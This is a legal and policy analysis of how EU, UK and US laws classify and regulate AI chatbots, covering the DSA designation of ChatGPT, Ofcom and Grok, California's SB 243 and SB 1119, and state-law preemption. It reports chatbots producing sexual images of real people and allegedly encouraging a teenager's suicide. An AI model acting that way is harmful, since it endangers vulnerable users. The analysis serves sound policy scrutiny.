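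The AI Act supports this reading. Lorente and Gardhouse point out that its Recital 119 uses a chatbot as an example of how AI can provide an online search engine. The chatbot searches, in principle, all websites and combines what it finds into a single output. Google and Bing now put generated summaries above their links, so a rule that depended on the list of links would start to exclude the services it was written for.

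The Verfassungsblog article also relies on economic harm. It cites research finding that users click through to sources 95.7 per cent less often from chatbots than from traditional search, and a survey in which publishers expected their search traffic to fall by 43 per cent over three years. It treats these figures as evidence for its interpretation, on the grounds that designation depends on systemic risk. That reasoning is doubtful, because designation depends on the definition and the number of users, and the assessment of risks comes afterwards. The figures are a reason to want ChatGPT under the DSA, but harming publishers does not make a service a search engine.

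Bassini objects that an intermediary is supposed to be neutral towards the content it handles. A search engine points to pages that other people wrote and has no editorial responsibility for them, whereas ChatGPT writes its own text, which may be closer to publishing. An earlier paper by Hacker, Engel and Mauer, which Lorente and Gardhouse discuss, made a similar point about hosting services, which store what users provide. The model, not the user, produces the text, and the EU's highest court has held that even an ordinary host can lose its status by actively promoting users' content.

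Lorente and Gardhouse reply that users provide some of what ChatGPT stores, namely their prompts and their "custom GPTs", versions of ChatGPT that paying users set up with their own instructions and can publish for others. They argue that custom GPTs make ChatGPT partly an online platform, like a social network. The Commission did not adopt that part of their argument, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many Europeans use custom GPTs.

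This reply shows that ChatGPT is an intermediary for some material, but not for its answers, which are what people worry about. Whether the objection succeeds may depend on which part of the DSA is at issue. The law protects intermediaries from liability for other people's content, so it would be odd to give OpenAI that protection for a false accusation its own model composed. Making OpenAI assess the risks of its service would be much less odd, since a company that writes the answers has, if anything, more control over those risks than one that only ranks links. Lorente and Gardhouse leave open whether the liability rules make sense for generated text. A court may eventually have to decide, since Amazon and Zalando have both challenged their own designations.

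### Duties that suit a chatbot and duties that don't

Most of the new duties are general enough to suit a chatbot. OpenAI must assess systemic risks every year, including risks to minors, mental health, elections and fundamental rights, and take reasonable measures to reduce them. It must also pay for independent audits and set up a separate compliance function. Bassini thinks the Commission could use these powers to require safeguards in the app itself, such as an emergency mechanism for users in immediate danger. The AI Act has no equivalent for an ordinary chatbot, because its systemic-risk duties apply to the model.

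OpenAI must also reassess the risks before it introduces any function likely to have a critical impact on them. Slaughter and May expect this to be harder for AI companies than for older services, because AI models and features change often and there is little guidance. But those frequent changes probably also make new assessments more necessary.

The advertising rules suit ChatGPT better than they would have a year earlier, because OpenAI began showing advertisements to European users in August 2026. It chose them at first by the topic of the conversation, general location and type of device. OpenAI will now have to keep a public archive of these advertisements. The archive can record who paid for an advertisement and whom it targeted, but it may be less useful for deciding whether the advertisement influenced the answer next to it. OpenAI says this does not happen.

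Other duties were written for services that rank or display other people's content. The largest services must offer at least one version of their recommender system that doesn't use profiling. On a video site, this means a feed that ignores what the user watched before. Bassini asks whether a chatbot has a recommender system at all. If choosing which websites to cite counts as recommending, OpenAI can probably offer a version without profiling. If adapting an answer to what the user said last month also counts, the duty would affect one of ChatGPT's main features.

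Access for researchers is similarly uneven. Approved researchers can request internal data, which could show, for instance, which newspapers ChatGPT cites. Vermeulen and Lemoine welcome a second right, which lets a wider group use data that is publicly accessible on the service's interface. On a social network, that includes millions of posts, but ChatGPT's conversations are mostly private, so this right may produce little beyond custom GPTs and conversations that users have chosen to share.

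The duty to assess the "dissemination" of illegal content also fits chatbots poorly. Lorente and Gardhouse concede that ChatGPT has no reposting, followers or feed, and that it writes each reply for one person. They still consider the risk comparable, because ChatGPT can produce illegal material on demand and adapt it to the user. They may be right, but the precautions differ. A social network can look for copies of a known image or slow the spread of a post, whereas a chatbot's owner has to stop the model from producing the material. The DSA allows for this difference by requiring measures suited to the particular risk, while the British law leaves less room for it.

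### Why Ofcom investigated X but not the Grok app

In early January 2026, X users were asking Grok's account on the network to produce sexual images of real people, including children, and the images were spreading. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation a week later. On 3 February, Ofcom (2026) announced that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by xAI's standalone Grok service.

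The reason lies in the three kinds of service that the Online Safety Act covers, which Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) had set out before the scandal. A user-to-user service lets people share content with one another. A search service searches more than one website or database. The third kind publishes pornographic images, video or audio, and its main duty is to keep children out with effective age checks. A chatbot is entirely outside the Act if it meets three conditions:

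- people can interact only with the chatbot, not with other users
- it doesn't search multiple websites or databases when it replies
- it cannot generate pornographic content

The companion app from the earlier example, with its months of personal conversation, could easily meet all three conditions. Its provider would then have no duties under the Act, even if the app gave terrible advice to a user in a crisis.

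Grok's app did not meet the third condition, since xAI allows it to produce pornography. That brings the app under the Act, but not all of its output. The duties on illegal content, in Part 3 of the Act, apply to content that users share with each other or encounter through search results, so they don't cover an image that Grok makes for one person without searching the web. Ofcom could therefore use the Act to ask xAI whether children were able to see Grok's pornography, but not why the app would make an illegal image for an adult. In February, it was still considering an investigation into children's access.

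When Grok's account posted an image on X, other users could see it, so X had duties to assess the risk, reduce it and remove the image quickly. When the app produced an image from the same request, no company had those duties until somebody uploaded it to a social network. From 6 February it was a crime in the UK to create such an image of an adult without consent, or to ask for one. A person typing the request into the app could therefore be committing an offence, while the company that fulfilled the request had no duty under the Online Safety Act to prevent it.

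Other authorities had wider powers. The Information Commissioner's Office opened an investigation into both X and xAI under data protection law, the kind of law Italy had used against ChatGPT in 2023. On 26 January, the European Commission opened an investigation into Grok and X's recommender systems under the DSA. It could do so because X was already a designated platform.

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), last updated on 14 October, shows that the case was still open but had been narrowed to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom had discovered that some accounts could see pornography on X without an age check, but X fixed this, and the fault had little to do with the reports about Grok. Ofcom has not yet decided whether X breached its duties on illegal content. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10 per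 cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

Ofcom also opened an investigation in January into Novi, whose Joi.com service offers companion chatbots. GRC Report's *Ofcom Turns Up the Heat on AI & Platform Safety* describes this as a case about age checks for pornography. Ofcom would not have had those grounds to investigate a companion chatbot that built an unhealthy relationship with a teenager but produced no pornography.

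### Duties about spreading content

British ministers called the gap a loophole, but Rei-Anderson (2026), in *Grokking the Online Safety Act*, thinks this understates the problem. Parliament built the Act around limiting the spread of harmful content, and adding chatbots to the list of regulated services would give their providers duties that make little sense for chatbots. When a user-to-user service assesses its risks, for example, it must consider how "easily, quickly and widely" people may disseminate content through it. An image that only one person sees doesn't spread at all, so a provider could conclude that the risk is low.

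Rei-Anderson also doubts that the Act covers as much of a chatbot's output as Ofcom has suggested. In November 2024, Ofcom wrote to companies that a site where users create chatbots for one another, such as Character.AI, is a user-to-user service, and that whatever those chatbots write is user-generated content. But the Act's duties on illegal content apply only to content that other users may encounter on the service, and a private conversation with a chatbot doesn't obviously qualify, even if another user created the chatbot.

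The Act's definition of search results is also hard to apply to chatbots. It covers content presented in response to a search request "made by the user". If a user asks for advice and the chatbot runs three searches to answer, it isn't clear that the user made a search request. If the user didn't, even ChatGPT's web searches might fall outside the duties on search content, although the Commission treats those searches as the reason for regulating ChatGPT in the EU.

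Rei-Anderson's main argument is convincing about the duties that mention dissemination, but some duties don't mention it. X must also manage the risk that somebody will use its service to commit a priority offence, a category that includes terrorism and child sexual abuse offences. That duty makes sense for an image generator, because making an image can itself be an offence. Extending the Act to chatbots would therefore achieve something, though legislators would have to choose which duties to extend and rewrite others.

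### What Parliament passed

The government asked Parliament for the power to do that later, by regulation. In early 2026 it proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill, which also covers knife crime and face coverings at protests. According to Tech Policy Press' *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms*, the amendment would let ministers change any provision of the Online Safety Act in relation to illegal AI-generated content, and one critic objected to using such wide-ranging powers for this purpose.

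The bill became law at the end of April. Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds section 216A to the Online Safety Act. The new section lets ministers make regulations to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI services in priority offences. Ministers can extend existing duties to AI services or create new ones, and give Ofcom powers to enforce them, but they cannot change how the Act defines harm.

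Section 216A lets ministers bring chatbots into the Act either by writing separate duties for AI services or by amending the definitions so that an AI service counts as a user-to-user service or a search service. Amending the definitions would be quicker, but it would produce the result Rei-Anderson warns about. The law would treat a chatbot as a social network, and its provider would have to report on how fast its replies spread even though they are private.

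The power covers only illegal content and priority offences. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes in *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) that chatbots can also produce dangerous material that is legal. It adds that the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, passed at the same time, may help protect children. That act lets ministers require internet services to restrict children's access to particular functions. According to DCMS's *Fact sheet* (2026), the government plans to lay its first regulations for children before Parliament by the end of 2026 and bring them into effect in spring 2027. The fact sheet describes them chiefly as a ban on social media for under-16s.

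No regulations under section 216A appear to have followed by early December. *The Online Safety Act* (Woodhouse, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing from October, still described the Act as covering user-to-user and search services, along with age checks for pornography. On 16 November the minister for online safety, Ian Murray, described its main duties in the same way when he laid new codes of practice before Parliament. According to *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026), the codes recommend that providers ban users who "generate, share or upload" child abuse material. The word "generate" suggests that Ofcom had image generators in mind, but the codes apply only to services that already have duties under the Act. Ministers must report to Parliament on their progress by 31 December unless they lay draft regulations first.

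### The risk of covering too much

Section 216A defines an AI service as any internet service all or "part of which" can generate AI content, however little of its content comes from AI. This would cover ChatGPT and Grok, but also a translation site, a photo editor that removes backgrounds, and a bank whose help page uses a language model. The act defines "AI" only as short for artificial intelligence and leaves the meaning of "AI-generated" to the regulations.

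That breadth is tolerable because the definition imposes no duties by itself. Ministers can exempt kinds of service or treat them differently, and an exemption for the bank's help page would be easy to write. Services closer to the problem are harder cases, and Rei-Anderson's example is Hugging Face, a site from which people download models. If the site had to assess every model for possible illegal output, it would face content moderation on a much larger scale, because one model can produce an unlimited number of images. A site that only offers downloads arguably doesn't generate anything and so isn't an AI service. But if it let visitors try a model on the site before downloading it, part of the service could generate content, and the definition would cover the site.

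Exempting all such sites would also be a mistake, because someone could use one to distribute models made to produce sexual images of real people. The Crime and Policing Act deals with part of this problem separately by making it a crime to make or supply "nudification" tools. It may make more sense to prosecute people who supply such models than to require a site to test every model it hosts.

Rei-Anderson also worries about privacy. Checking a social network for illegal content mostly means checking what people have chosen to show others, but checking a chatbot could mean monitoring conversations about people's health, marriages or legal problems. Some companies already do this, though it is unclear how much. OpenAI's automated monitoring flagged the account of a person who later carried out a school shooting in Canada, and the company suspended the account without telling the police. After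 a case like that, a provider with a legal duty and a possible fine of 10 per cent of its revenue would probably monitor and report more.

For images, the regulations could reduce the problem by requiring providers to test what their models will produce and to block illegal output, without keeping or reading conversations. These measures work less well for offences that develop over many messages, such as planning an attack, because each reply may be legal on its own.

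### One chatbot with different features

The two laws treat the same language model differently depending on the features around it.

| Version of the chatbot | EU Digital Services Act | UK Online Safety Act, before any new regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to one user without searching the web | Probably not a search engine | Outside, unless it can generate pornography |
| Also searches the web | A search engine, with the strictest duties from 45 million monthly users | A search service, but only for content it finds by searching |
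| Also makes pornographic images for one user | No change | Age checks |
| Runs inside a social network | Covered through the network | Covered where users can share the output |
| Lets users publish their own chatbots | Perhaps an online platform as well | A user-to-user service, though private replies are doubtful |

Web search matters for some risks. A chatbot that summarises newspapers can take away their readers, and one that cites sources can favour some over others, so it is reasonable to make duties to address those risks depend on search. But the table shows that much more than that depends on search. Web search doesn't affect whether a chatbot will edit a photograph to undress somebody or encourage a delusion, yet in the EU, ChatGPT's owner has to assess those risks under the DSA only because ChatGPT can search the web.

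The law firm Burges Salmon interprets the Commission's approach as classifying services by what they do rather than what they are called. In *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*, it advises the makers of other assistants with web search to prepare for designation. Classifying by function is better than classifying by label, but a chatbot has many functions, and the Commission chose search, for which it already had a category.

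A company can also add or remove such features. The maker of a companion app that searches the web for conversation topics could drop the search and lose little. OpenAI is unlikely to drop search from ChatGPT, since it is a large part of what people use ChatGPT for. Another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, which sets competition rules for the largest technology companies, gives chatbot makers a reason to offer search. Search Engine Journal reports that, under a July 2026 decision on Google, makers of chatbots with search functions can get access to Google's search data if their chatbots meet the Act's definition of a search engine.

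American laws on companion chatbots for minors avoid some of this by naming the product. Legislators in the EU and the UK have now also written rules specifically about the kind of images that started the Grok case. The AI Act's new ban on systems that produce such images applies whether or not the system can search the web or has other users. The British offence of supplying nudification tools doesn't depend on those features either, but it would be harder to apply to a general chatbot like Grok, which people use for many other things.

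## Companion chatbot laws in California and the US Congress

A companion app can fall entirely outside Britain's Online Safety Act, but some American legislators have written laws specifically for companion chatbots. They therefore have to distinguish a companion from a general assistant such as ChatGPT, which is hard because many people use one product as both. A teenager may ask it for help with an essay in the afternoon and talk to it about a break-up at night, in the same window and with the same memory of earlier conversations.

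*SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists eight cases in which a chatbot allegedly contributed to self-harm, suicide or violence by teenagers and young adults. Two involve Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, and six involve ChatGPT. ChatGPT has far more users, so the count doesn't show that it is the more dangerous product. But a law limited to apps sold as companions would not have covered the six ChatGPT cases. One of these concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. ChatGPT allegedly validated his suicidal thoughts for months and discouraged him from seeking help from his family.

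### SB 243 and what a chatbot is capable of

Governor Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) on 13 October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that converses in natural language, gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by having "anthropomorphic features" and being able to sustain a relationship over several interactions.

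The test is therefore what a chatbot can do. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims points out that, unless an exemption applies, the chatbot's purpose doesn't decide whether it is a companion. The act doesn't define "social needs". It also doesn't make clear whether the ability to sustain a relationship is a requirement or only one example of how a chatbot might meet those needs.

SB 243 excludes three kinds of product:

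- bots used only for customer service, business operations, internal research, technical assistance or "productivity and analysis related to source information"
- video-game bots that can only talk about the game, and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct
- stand-alone voice-controlled speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor produce output likely to elicit an emotional response

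Legislators added the exemptions for games and speakers late, and replaced outside audits with self-reporting. The bill lost some supporters because of these changes, according to a California Legislature analysis.

The duties are fairly light. Operators must have a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Operators must also disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think it was human. If they know a user is a minor, they must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and remind the user every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

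### The veto of AB 1064

Hours after signing SB 243, Newsom vetoed Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064, which defined companion chatbots more narrowly. It covered generative AI systems that simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. But its rule was much stricter, and would have barred companies from offering such a chatbot to children if it was foreseeably capable of harmful behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm or having sexual conversations (California Legislature, *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)*, 2025).

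Newsom wrote that these restrictions were so broad that they "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of the products, as Newsday (2025) reported. The main cause of that risk was probably the bill's safety standard rather than its definition, since he had just signed a law with a broader definition. A language model can produce almost any text, and a persistent user can often get past its safeguards, so few companies could show that their product was "not foreseeably capable" of any of the listed behaviour. The safest course would have been to exclude everyone under 18. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reports another objection, that the bill would have required factually accurate answers and so made companies and regulators judges of what is true.

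Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed the veto on lobbying. The group, which sponsored the bill, argued that companies should have to meet basic safety requirements before offering companion chatbots to minors. On that view, if a company can't meet them, minors should not be allowed to use its chatbot. That is persuasive for an app whose only purpose is companionship, but less so for a general assistant, because a child who can't use the assistant also loses its help with homework.

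### Adam's Law

Early in 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI proposed a ballot measure on chatbots, but dropped it after other child-safety and civil-society groups criticised its content and the attempt to bypass the legislature. Legislators then used its framework for SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) called the bill a step in the right direction but opposed it unless amended. The Senate approved the final version 39–0, and Newsom signed it on 10 September. Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported the bill.

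SB 1119 keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). It covers much of the same behaviour as AB 1064, but only requires companies to take "reasonable measures" to prevent it. This behaviour includes encouraging a child to self-harm, expressing romantic interest, claiming to be conscious and encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. As with SB 1047, Newsom accepted a category once it carried lighter duties.

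Operators must determine users' ages or give everyone most of the protections for children. By default, a child's account will have no memory of earlier conversations and no push notifications, and the child can use the chatbot for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. If there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, the operator must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. The act lets operators choose between the two, although Lecher describes the alert to parents as mandatory.

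Most of these duties start on 1 July 2027. But SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors. It sets no later date for the deletion, so those duties should end on 1 January 2027. Apparently, neither act will require break reminders for children or measures against sexual images during the six months in between. The suicide protocol remains in force during that period.

The rule on memory also gives companies a way to argue that the children's version of a chatbot is not a companion chatbot, so the law's duties don't apply to it. The ability to sustain a relationship across conversations is part of the definition, and turning off memory for children removes much of that ability. A court would probably reject this argument because a parent can turn the memory back on and the system can still use it, but the argument would be stronger for a version with no memory at all.

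### New York and the GUARD Act

New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, has nearly the same three-part test as AB 1064. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* considers California's SB 243 slightly broader because its definition does not mention retained user history or unsolicited prompts. The California Broadband & Video Association, an industry group, considers California's definition too broad. According to a California Assembly analysis of another chatbot bill, the association asked legislators to adopt New York's definition instead.

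In October 2025, US Senator Josh Hawley and a bipartisan group introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban minors from using AI companions. The original text defined these as chatbots "designed to encourage or facilitate" simulated friendship, companionship, emotional interaction or therapy. It also required age checks for every chatbot, companion or not. EFF, a digital-rights group, objected that the definitions could cover ChatGPT, customer-service bots, search summaries and research tools.

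The Senate Judiciary Committee rewrote the bill and approved it unanimously. The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), printed in May, contains both versions. The new version limits age checks to AI companions, which it defines by their behavior. A chatbot is a companion if it simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction in one of two ways. It can show persistent affection or engage with the user's emotional disclosures, or it can have a lasting persona and present itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity. The bill then went to the full Senate, where it awaited a vote.

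| Law or bill | Defining test | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 and SB 1119 | Capability: can it meet social needs? | Bots with only business or technical uses; limited game bots; some smart speakers |
| California, AB 1064 (vetoed) | Behaviour: memory, unprompted emotional questions and personal dialogue | Customer service; research and productivity tools |
| New York | Design: the same three features | Customer service; tools mainly designed and marketed for research or efficiency |
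| GUARD Act, 2025 text | Design: is it meant to encourage or facilitate simulated companionship? | Bots confined to a narrow purpose |
| GUARD Act, 2026 text | Behaviour: affection, emotional exchanges or a lasting persona | Bots confined to a narrow purpose |

### Four products

The companion app from the running example is the easiest case to classify. Both California's definition and the GUARD Act's cover it because it has a name and a personality, remembers months of conversation and exists to meet social needs. New York's definition probably covers it too, but the app maker might avoid this by removing unprompted questions such as "Are you still upset about yesterday?", even though a user could remain just as attached to the app without them.

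A general assistant with memory probably counts as a companion chatbot under California law. It gives human-like answers, can refer back to what a user said last month, and can comfort somebody who is lonely. The exclusion for productivity tools applies only to a bot "used only" for the listed purposes, and people use ChatGPT for more than that. The Assembly committee wrote that ChatGPT and Gemini "can also be companion chatbots", and CalMatters (2025) treated ChatGPT as covered when Newsom signed SB 243. A law named after a boy who had confided in ChatGPT would also presumably apply to ChatGPT. But no court appears to have decided the question, and a committee's view of a statute passed the year before does not bind a court.

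In New York, the maker of the same assistant could argue either that it doesn't ask emotional questions unprompted or that it is mainly a tool for research and efficiency. Under the GUARD Act, whether the assistant counts as a companion could change from one conversation to the next. If a girl writes that her parents are divorcing and the assistant replies with sympathy and questions, it is unclear whether that exchange simulates an "emotional interaction", and whether it makes the whole assistant a companion for every user. A company that wanted to keep teenage users could reduce its legal risk by training the assistant to answer such messages with only a phone number, but that isn't obviously better for the girl.

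A shop's customer-service bot is outside California's definition as long as people use it only for customer service. *California’s Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* (2025), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, warned before SB 243 became law that the definition might cover more than emotionally engaging chatbots. Suppose the shop's bot runs on a general language model and a lonely customer talks to it every night about his marriage. The bot is no longer "used only" for customer service, although the shop never intended any other use. The act does not specify whether the customer's use counts or only the shop's. The shop can avoid the problem by making the bot refuse unrelated topics, which would also help take it outside the GUARD Act's definition of a chatbot.

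Whether these laws cover a video-game character depends on how freely it can talk. A blacksmith who discusses only swords and quests is outside both California's definition and the GUARD Act's. If players can get him to talk about their schoolwork or their moods, he loses California's video-game exemption, though he counts as a companion only if he can also meet social needs. A character in a game about depression loses the exemption if he can discuss mental health, even if he discusses it only as part of the plot. The GUARD Act has no exemption for games. A free-talking character who acts as the player's loyal friend would fit its definition well, since he has a lasting persona and presents himself as a fictional character, and minors could then not play that part of the game.

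### How wide the category should be

Child-safety groups have reason to worry about narrow definitions. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are trying to write the rules to exempt some of their key products. An exemption for products marketed as general tools would suit those companies, because they can easily change their marketing, which is a poor guide to how teenagers use a product.

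The strongest objections to these laws are to bans. ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, argues in *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) that young people use companions as tutors and coaches and to practise social skills, and that most don't mistake them for friends. It adds that strict age checks threaten adults' privacy and free speech too. A cartoon fox reading tutor that encourages a child every day might count as an AI companion under the GUARD Act, and the child would then lose it. The tutor might also count under California's SB 1119, whose exemption for educational use covers only colleges and universities, but the child could keep using it, with time limits that a parent can change.

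In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, another paper for the same think tank, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and recommends parental controls and safeguards against documented harms instead of bans. SB 1119 already includes much of what Ambrose recommends, but it also contains versions of two measures Ambrose criticises, age verification and content restrictions.

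Much of the dispute about breadth comes from attaching every duty to the same category. Limits on simulated romance or emotional dependence make sense only for a chatbot that can form something like a relationship, while a duty not to encourage suicide makes sense for any chatbot, including one that has no memory and that the user has never used before. Some of the eight cases on the committee's list, such as that of a Finnish student who allegedly used ChatGPT to help plan a stabbing, have little to do with companionship.

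The GUARD Act partly separates these duties. Its ban applies only to AI companions, but its fines of up to $250,000 apply to anyone who knowingly or recklessly offers any chatbot that induces minors to harm themselves or engages them in sexual content. California requires its suicide protocol only for companion chatbots. If a court decided that ChatGPT was not a companion chatbot, OpenAI would not have to follow the limits on romance and flattery or have that protocol.

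## The proposed US ban on state AI laws

On 22 May 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill, H.R. 1, that would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing nearly all laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. This single provision covered frontier models, chatbots, credit scorers and software that ranks job applicants. Less than five months later, California enacted its first companion chatbot law, the kind of law the ban was meant to block. The Senate had removed the ban from the bill, but the Trump administration and members of Congress have since tried other ways to override state AI laws, an approach lawyers call preemption.

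### What the moratorium covered

*Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel 2025), a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, quotes the proposed ban's definitions of "AI system" and "automated decision system". The ban defined an AI system as almost anything, including hardware, that runs on AI "in whole or in part". It defined an automated decision system as software based on machine learning, statistics, data analysis or AI whose score, recommendation or other simplified output served to "materially influence or replace human decision making".

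The second definition closely follows the wording that New York City's Local Law 144 uses to decide which hiring tools need a bias audit. An overly broad definition in that law would make some employers pay for audits they don't need, whereas in the moratorium it would have cost people legal protections that had little to do with AI. A state could not have written special rules even for a credit scorer as simple as Bank A's, because logistic regression is statistical modelling.

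The ban had exceptions, which Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, explain for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. A state could still enforce a law if:

- its main purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI or help people deploy it
- its main purpose and effect was to simplify procedures such as licensing and zoning in a way that helped AI adoption
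- it imposed no substantive requirements on AI, for instance on design, data or liability, except ones that federal law imposed or that applied equally to non-AI systems with comparable functions
- any fee it charged was reasonable, based on cost and the same for comparable non-AI systems

The House version also spared provisions that imposed criminal liability. The Senate Commerce Committee dropped that exception in its own text of June 2025.

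### Which state laws it could have blocked

Haykel examined 16 state laws and judged that the moratorium would likely void six, possibly void eight and probably leave two in force. The six include Illinois' ban on discriminatory uses of AI in employment, Colorado's 2024 act and a California law that requires developers of generative AI to describe their training data. The two that were probably safe govern how state agencies in California and New Hampshire use AI, which Haykel did not regard as interstate commerce.

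The eight laws that the ban might have blocked show how broad its wording was. One is a New York law that restricts "addictive" social media feeds for children. A feed fits the bill's definition of AI because it predicts which posts a user will look at and recommends them. Another is Texas's general privacy law, which lets people opt out of automated profiling when it leads to significant decisions about them. Haykel doubts that Congress meant to block such laws, but finds it hard to read the text in a way that exempts them.

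Americans for Responsible Innovation has campaigned against preemption, so it had a reason to read the bill broadly. But *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back*, from MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, went further. Its list of laws the ban seemed likely to prohibit included children's social media laws that restrict algorithmic recommendations, as well as laws on driverless cars, facial recognition and political deepfakes.

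### The supporters' reading

Frazier and Thierer replied that the moratorium targeted only laws that single out AI, so companies would still have had to obey general laws on consumer protection, civil rights, defective products and privacy. Where the wording was unclear, they expected courts to favour the states, because American courts often presume that Congress does not mean to override state law unless it clearly says so. They accepted that the moratorium could block an AI-specific clause inside a privacy law. The two sides therefore agreed about laws such as Colorado's and disagreed mainly about laws such as New York's, which affect AI without naming it.

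The exception for general laws was weaker than Frazier and Thierer suggest. They advised a state worried about AI discrimination in lending to strengthen its anti-discrimination law "for all automated decision-making systems used in lending". But automated decision systems were one of the three things the moratorium would have stopped states from regulating. To qualify for the exception, the state would have had to impose the same duties on comparable systems outside the moratorium's definitions, which were so broad that few such systems existed. A points formula that a manager wrote by hand might have been one. Colorado's 2026 act covers such formulas as well as learned scores, so it might have survived the moratorium more easily than the 2024 act it replaced.

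Amendments to older laws are also hard to classify. Tennessee has long protected people's names and likenesses, and in 2024 it extended that protection to AI imitations of their voices. A court would see a general law if it looked at the whole statute, but an AI law if it looked only at the amendment. Haykel expected states to argue that such amendments merely close a loophole, but could not predict how courts would respond.

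### The Senate vote

The Senate can pass a budget bill by simple majority, but only if its provisions concern the budget. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore tied the ban to federal money for broadband. Under his first version, states that regulated AI would have lost access to a $42 billion programme. He later renamed the ban a "temporary pause" and said states risked losing access to only $500 million, though Democrats argued the wording still put the full amount at risk. Forty state attorneys general from both parties opposed the ban, as did several Republican senators.

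On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed ban. The margin is weak evidence of what senators thought of its definitions, because some of the Republican opponents objected that Congress was infringing states' rights, and that objection would apply even to a ban with perfect definitions.

### More than 1,000 bills

Supporters of the moratorium often cited the number of state bills. Frazier and Thierer wrote that legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI-related bills in the first five months of 2025, "the vast majority of them state bills". They did not say who counted the bills, how many dealt with each subject, how many became law, or how many would have imposed duties on companies that train models.

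These omissions matter because "AI bills" cover very different subjects. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* describes bills ranging from study committees to rules for developers. States also legislate on deepfakes, on their own agencies' use of AI, and on subsidies for computing and training programmes. The moratorium would not have affected subsidies or most rules for agencies, so a count of all AI bills includes some that its supporters did not want to stop. The count also includes bills that never pass, as most don't.

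Frazier and Thierer illustrate the burden of a patchwork of state laws with two bills about AI developers, New York's RAISE Act and a similar proposal in Illinois, which together would have required separate reports and regular outside audits. The example is fair, but a bill about deepfakes in political advertising doesn't add to that burden. Of the 16 laws in Haykel's paper, only three put duties on developers of AI systems or providers of generative AI, and only one of those is mainly about how a company trained its model. Haykel chose the laws to illustrate different policy areas, so the proportion may not hold for the 1,000 bills.

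A year later, Representative Scott Peters still warned of "a fifty-state patchwork" in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. But when Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the state laws the bill targets, its examples are three statutes on frontier models, from California, New York and Illinois. Three different laws can still be a nuisance for a developer, and more states may follow. That is a reasonable case for one national standard on frontier models, but not for overriding laws on hiring software or social media feeds.

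### From "onerous" laws to "development"

Alvarez (2025) reported in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* that House Republican leaders considered putting preemption into the annual defence bill in November 2025. That attempt failed too, and on 11 December President Trump signed an executive order instead. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

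"Onerous" describes how heavy a law's burden is, not what kind of AI system it covers, so the order could apply to a rule on tenant screening as easily as to one on frontier models. The Commerce Department was supposed to list the onerous laws within 90 days and missed the deadline. MultiState reports that the threat to broadband money still led Virginia's legislators to hold back. Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, pointed out that the order could not cancel any state law by itself. The Federal Trade Commission tried another approach in July 2026, proposing a policy statement that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC says the commission has no power to override state laws this way.

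In March 2026, the White House began to distinguish between kinds of rule. It proposed that Congress stop states from regulating AI *development*, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States would keep their general child-protection laws but could not penalise developers for other people's illegal use of their models.

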